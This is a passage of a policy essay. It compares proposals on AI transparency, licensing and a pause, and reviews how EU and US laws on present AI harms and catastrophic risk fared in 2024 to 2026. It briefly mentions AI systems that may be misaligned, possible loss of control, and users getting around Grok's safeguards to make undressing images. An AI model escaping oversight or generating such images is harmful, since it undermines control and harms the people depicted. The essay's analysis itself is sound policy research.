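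They propose 15 goals of this kind, including a register of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they studied let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. They think such comparisons matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers. If every developer had to keep records, the one with the least documentation would look bad in court.

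They call the cost of registration practically negligible, which is plausible for OpenAI. Fifteen duties together could be a heavier burden for a small developer, so it matters where a law sets its threshold.

In July 2025 Bommasani and colleagues published a new version of their case in *Science*, calling for more transparency, outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. The article also lists several authors' ties to AI companies, which Casper and colleagues had criticised the earlier statement for omitting. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends "evidence-generating policy".

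The two groups now agree on much of what governments should do first, but not on how to respond to evidence that is alarming but incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which findings would trigger which response, as governments do in disaster planning. People who disagree about whether a finding will ever appear could still agree on what to do if it does. The plan works only if the evidence comes early enough to act on, and a fast-moving danger might produce the evidence and the disaster at the same time.

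### Common ground with AI 2027

In July 2025 some of the people behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" met at a workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found hardly any. The result was Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published that November. Its authors agree on these measures:

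- Developers of frontier models should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should examine models during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and for outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
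- Governments should watch for companies that make rapid progress in secret by automating AI research.

They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.

The agreement depends on AI behaving like a normal technology, which both groups expect it to do until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their framework will have failed if someone builds and deploys such a system within a decade. At the time, the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for it ranged from 2030 to 2035. For them, the shared list covers a few years of preparation, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it could serve for decades.

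### Open models, licences and a pause

Narayanan and Kapoor want open models because they spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Lifland mainly wants to stop anyone from building an existentially dangerous system until people know how to make it safe. That rules out publishing such a system, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The two aims conflict only for models near that level of danger, but the two sides would have to agree on where that level is.

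On licensing, Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block public releases and companies' internal use of a model. He admits that some decisions would be contested because risk assessment is immature, but he trusts the companies' judgement even less. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such a power would keep growing as models improve. Marcus is closer to Lifland, although he thinks the extinction warnings are wrong.

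They disagree most about whether to pause AI research. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research only as fast as it needed to keep its lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, more time than the lead alone would provide. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries could enforce such limits, and they worry that defenders would lose access to better tools while determined attackers built their own.

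The two sides may be closest on automated AI research, which Narayanan has also suggested regulating. Lifland's group estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation by about two months. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland wants a longer wait. People who doubt that AI will ever run its own research have less reason to want any wait, but in their view the downside would be a few months' delay in using the best models for that work.

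## What have lawmakers done about present harms and about catastrophic risk?

Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk, and they have delayed, weakened or blocked laws on both. In some places, measures on catastrophic risk have advanced while measures on present harms have stalled. Companies' objections, late preparations and a White House that opposes most AI rules explain this better than the claim that talk of extinction is pushing present harms off the agenda.

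The table lists the main measures. "Catastrophic risk" here includes any disaster with mass casualties or loss of control over AI, so it is much broader than extinction.

| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Partly applies; high-risk duties delayed | Both |
| Colorado AI Act | Signed May 2024 | Replaced May 2026; new version starts January 2027 | Present harms |
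| US Take It Down Act | Signed May 2025 | In force | Present harms |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Signed August 2025 | In force | Present harms |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Signed September 2025 | In force | Catastrophic risk |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Signed October 2025 | In force | Present harms |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed December 2025 | In force | Opposes state rules of both kinds |
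| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Starts January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
| Utah HB 286 | Early 2026 | Failed | Both |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | In force July 2026 | New bans apply from 2 December | Mostly present harms |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Not passed; a cosponsor is rewriting it | Catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Not passed | Catastrophic risk |
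| White House accord | September 2026 | Signed; voluntary | Mostly catastrophic risk |

California's laws count somewhat against the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracts lawmakers from present harms. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the day he signed SB 243, but his reason was that it might amount to banning minors from using them.

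Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House vote was 409 to 2. Few proposals about AI are that popular, so we can't infer from this vote how a more divisive measure would fare if it had to compete with talk of extinction for lawmakers' attention.

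### Three reasons a measure can fail

*Displacement* is when lawmakers drop or shrink a measure on present harms because catastrophic risk has taken its place, votes or time. *Industry lobbying* is when companies persuade lawmakers to do so because the measure would cost money. *Deregulation* is when a government opposes new rules on AI in general.

Each of these three explanations should leave a different pattern in legislation. If concern about catastrophic risk displaces concern about present harms, measures on catastrophic risk should advance while measures on present harms stall. If the cause is deregulation, both should stall. If the cause is lobbying, the duties that are most expensive for companies should be weakened most, whatever danger they address, and cheap ones should survive. The three can also combine, for instance if a company lobbies against a law on biased software by arguing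 that the law is trivial compared with the danger of superintelligence.

### How Europe delayed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. Makers of *high-risk* systems, those that could seriously affect someone's safety or rights, must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Software that decides who gets welfare benefits also counts as high-risk, so the category would cover a system like the Dutch risk model.

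These duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

Companies pushed for the delay. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European firms, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" to give them time to comply and the EU time to simplify the rules, according to Euronews (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* adds that they feared for Europe's place in the global AI race, and that the Commission wasn't yet willing to grant a general delay. The Commission had changed its mind by 19 November, when it proposed the Omnibus. Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* attributed the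 change to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration.

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the European Union's Omnibus, lawmakers attributed the delay to technical standards and national supervisory authorities that were not ready on time. The standards were supposed to show companies how to comply. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, thought the original date had become practically impossible to meet.

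Civil society groups had already disputed that excuse in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), where they wrote that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards. If so, companies helped create the problem they then cited. But companies didn't control how quickly governments set up supervisors, so some delay might have been necessary even if the standards had been on time.

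In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, forty organisations, most of them rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject the Omnibus altogether. They complained that the Commission had gone far beyond technical changes without an impact assessment, and that people would lose timely protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools. They also defended the rule that makers who decide for themselves that a system isn't high-risk must list it in a public register. The Commission had wanted to drop that rule, but the final law keeps it in a simpler form.

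The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Both defenders and critics of the Act's rules were dissatisfied with the Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it weakened the Act and emboldened lobbyists. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time.

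Late standards can justify a later deadline, but they don't explain every change. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers said the old duty burdened smaller firms, which fits the lobbying explanation better than any problem with standards.

### New bans in the same law

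The Omnibus also added protection from a present harm. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers systems built to make such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or a way to report misuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material, so they can still legally use an image editor with poor safeguards for other things.

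The second part matters most after the Grok episode, because xAI could have said it never built its chatbot to undress people. Under the new rule, a company that offers such a system in Europe also needs adequate safeguards and is expected to respond when users get around them.

Another amendment lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Lawmakers gave the example of software that scores applications for public permits. The change could help an authority discover discrimination before it harms thousands of families, but the authority would also have to handle data that people have good reason to keep private.

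The bans risked holding up the delay, which was in the same bill. Finland warned in comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026) that adding prohibited practices could complicate and slow the legislation. Companies needed the new dates before the old ones arrived in August. In March, DigitalEurope's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) urged Parliament and the Council to request a separate bill for the delay and pass it quickly. Parliament and the Council kept the bans and the delay in one law and still met the deadline.

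### Did extinction displace Europe's protections?

One fact is consistent with the claim that concern about catastrophic risk displaces action on present harms. The chief executives wanted relief from the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed only the high-risk rules. The rules on catastrophic risk had applied since August 2025. An AlgorithmWatch campaigner could argue that Europe acted on hypothetical dangers before it protected jobseekers from AI systems already in use.

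Timing is a simpler explanation. By November 2025 the model rules were already in effect and developers had a code of practice for complying with them, while the high-risk standards were still missing. The model rules also apply to a few firms, whereas the high-risk rules apply to schools, banks and employers across the continent.

Companies cited competitiveness and missing standards, the forty organisations cited rights and procedure, and neither side mentioned extinction. Officials might have had unstated reasons, but every documented step in the Omnibus can be explained without them. Industry lobbying and late preparations are enough to explain the delay, and lawmakers still had time to address present harms, as the new bans show.

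### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's original AI Act was the broadest American state law on biased software. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Companies that used AI this way also had to assess its effects, tell people when it played a substantial part in a decision, and let people appeal unfavorable decisions.

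Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but said he was worried about its impact on the technology industry, and he asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect. Companies complained about the cost and about having to follow different rules in each state. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

The federal government then joined the opponents. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump claimed that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court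 had ruled.

The new law relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had opposed the federal attacks on state laws, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Notices have some value, since Dutch parents would have benefited from knowing that a risk model had selected them. But people harmed by discrimination must discover and prove it themselves. The old law tried to prevent that harm by requiring companies to look for discrimination first.

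Lobbying and deregulation both contributed to Colorado's retreat, though it is hard to say how much each mattered. Polis's doubts and the first delay came before Trump's order, so federal pressure can't have started the retreat. The lawsuits may still have led legislators to retreat further than they otherwise would have.

Warnings about extinction played no visible part in the dispute over the anti-discrimination law. The closest link is Elon Musk, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone and whose company, xAI, sued to block the law. But xAI had an ordinary commercial reason to sue, whether or not Musk had ever mentioned extinction.

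California's SB 53 survived the same period and is still in force, but this doesn't necessarily show that lawmakers care more about catastrophe, because SB 53 had far fewer opponents. It puts its main duties on a few very rich developers, while Colorado asked thousands of employers, lenders and hospitals to test the software they use. Laws on present harms often have to cover that many organizations because people get hurt where the software is used, so these laws will tend to meet wider resistance even if nobody is thinking about superintelligence.

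### One national rule

The campaign to override state AI laws threatens efforts to address both present harms and catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried to override those laws by other means. Trump's order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's could conflict with federal rules and so have no effect. EPIC argues that neither a president nor the commission has the power to erase state laws.

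The industry argues for a single national AI standard mainly on cost, and its trade group CCIA estimated that one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure relies on the group's own assumptions. Most of the saving therefore depends on national rules speeding up adoption as much as CCIA expects.

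Utah is the clearest example of deregulation setting back efforts on both present harms and catastrophic risk. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan for their models and a child protection plan for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

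The letter doesn't prove that the White House killed the bill, since state senators may have had their own objections. Still, the bill's provisions on children's chatbots and on dangerous models failed together. If fear of catastrophe had pushed out the protections for children, the safety plan requirement should have survived. Fiefia, who has since won a state senate seat, told a Washington panel in December that he would bring the bill back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

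Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA, a tech industry trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft law that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the freeze and predicted that companies would use it to get state protections struck down in court.

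Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Act's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers.

One clause in the bill is strong evidence against the simple claim that catastrophic risk distracts lawmakers from present harms. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill, which is itself about catastrophic risk, would therefore override state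 laws on that subject while leaving many laws about present harms in place. If judges read "developer" broadly, however, it could also override some consumer protections.

Fiefia proposed a similar division of work at the December panel. States would handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and the federal government would handle catastrophes that cross state lines. Different legislatures would then take up the two agendas, which would reduce but not eliminate competition for lawmakers' time.

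### A ban and a promise

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar took a much harder line in September. Common Dreams reports that their bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Jacobin adds that the bill would direct the government to seek international treaties. The bill needs a definition of superintelligence that a regulator can apply before anyone has built one, and writing it will be difficult. Sanders also calls for a national moratorium on new data centres, so his programme combines fear of extinction with a demand that many critics of AI hype share.

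On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these promises. If Congress decides because of the accord that a law is unnecessary, the accord will have weakened the response to catastrophic risk, even though that risk is supposedly getting all the attention.

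In an essay that autumn in The Contrarian, a political publication, a critic welcomed some effects of the alarm. More lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation, the critic wrote, and states and cities had begun a flurry of new work. But the critic also shared the worry that such warnings help companies blame the machine. This is one writer's impression, and the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face. It suggests that alarm can help put a law on the agenda but also lead lawmakers to target the wrong thing.

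### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, so it has passed no laws yet.

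Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. She also wants disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

Other Democratic plans cover present harms. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make a developer liable when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The bill could apply to both a defamatory chatbot and a swarm of AI agents that breaks into another company. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and audits before release. House Democrats have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

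Most of this legislation will be hard to pass. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means every Democrat plus 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance for light-touch rules. The push for deregulation will therefore remain a serious obstacle to both agendas. National Law Review expects bills on children's online safety and chip exports to have the best odds.

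Committee time could become a fairer test than final votes of whether present harms and catastrophic risk compete for lawmakers' attention. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If the same committee has to deal with superintelligence, deepfakes and biased hiring software, its members will have to choose which gets a hearing first.

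### What a record of bills can show about cause

The laws already passed show that lawmakers can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk. They don't show how many more protections against present harms would exist if nobody had mentioned extinction. A legislature may also drop an idea before anyone writes a bill, and a list like the one above would not include it.

Close study of a single measure can better show whether concern about catastrophic risk displaced work on present harms. For example, a committee chair's notes recording that she postponed a bill on hiring software to make room for a hearing on superintelligence would be good evidence of displacement in that case. The published accounts of the Omnibus and of Colorado's law contain nothing similar, but such accounts rarely include private conversations.

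Researchers could also compare large numbers of bills. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 of them, about 12 percent, became law. If talk of extinction cut the success rate of bills on present harms from 12 to 8 percent, researchers would need about 900 such bills from before the surge in talk and another 900 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Even that may be too few, because states copy each other's bills, and copies of the same proposal aren't independent evidence.
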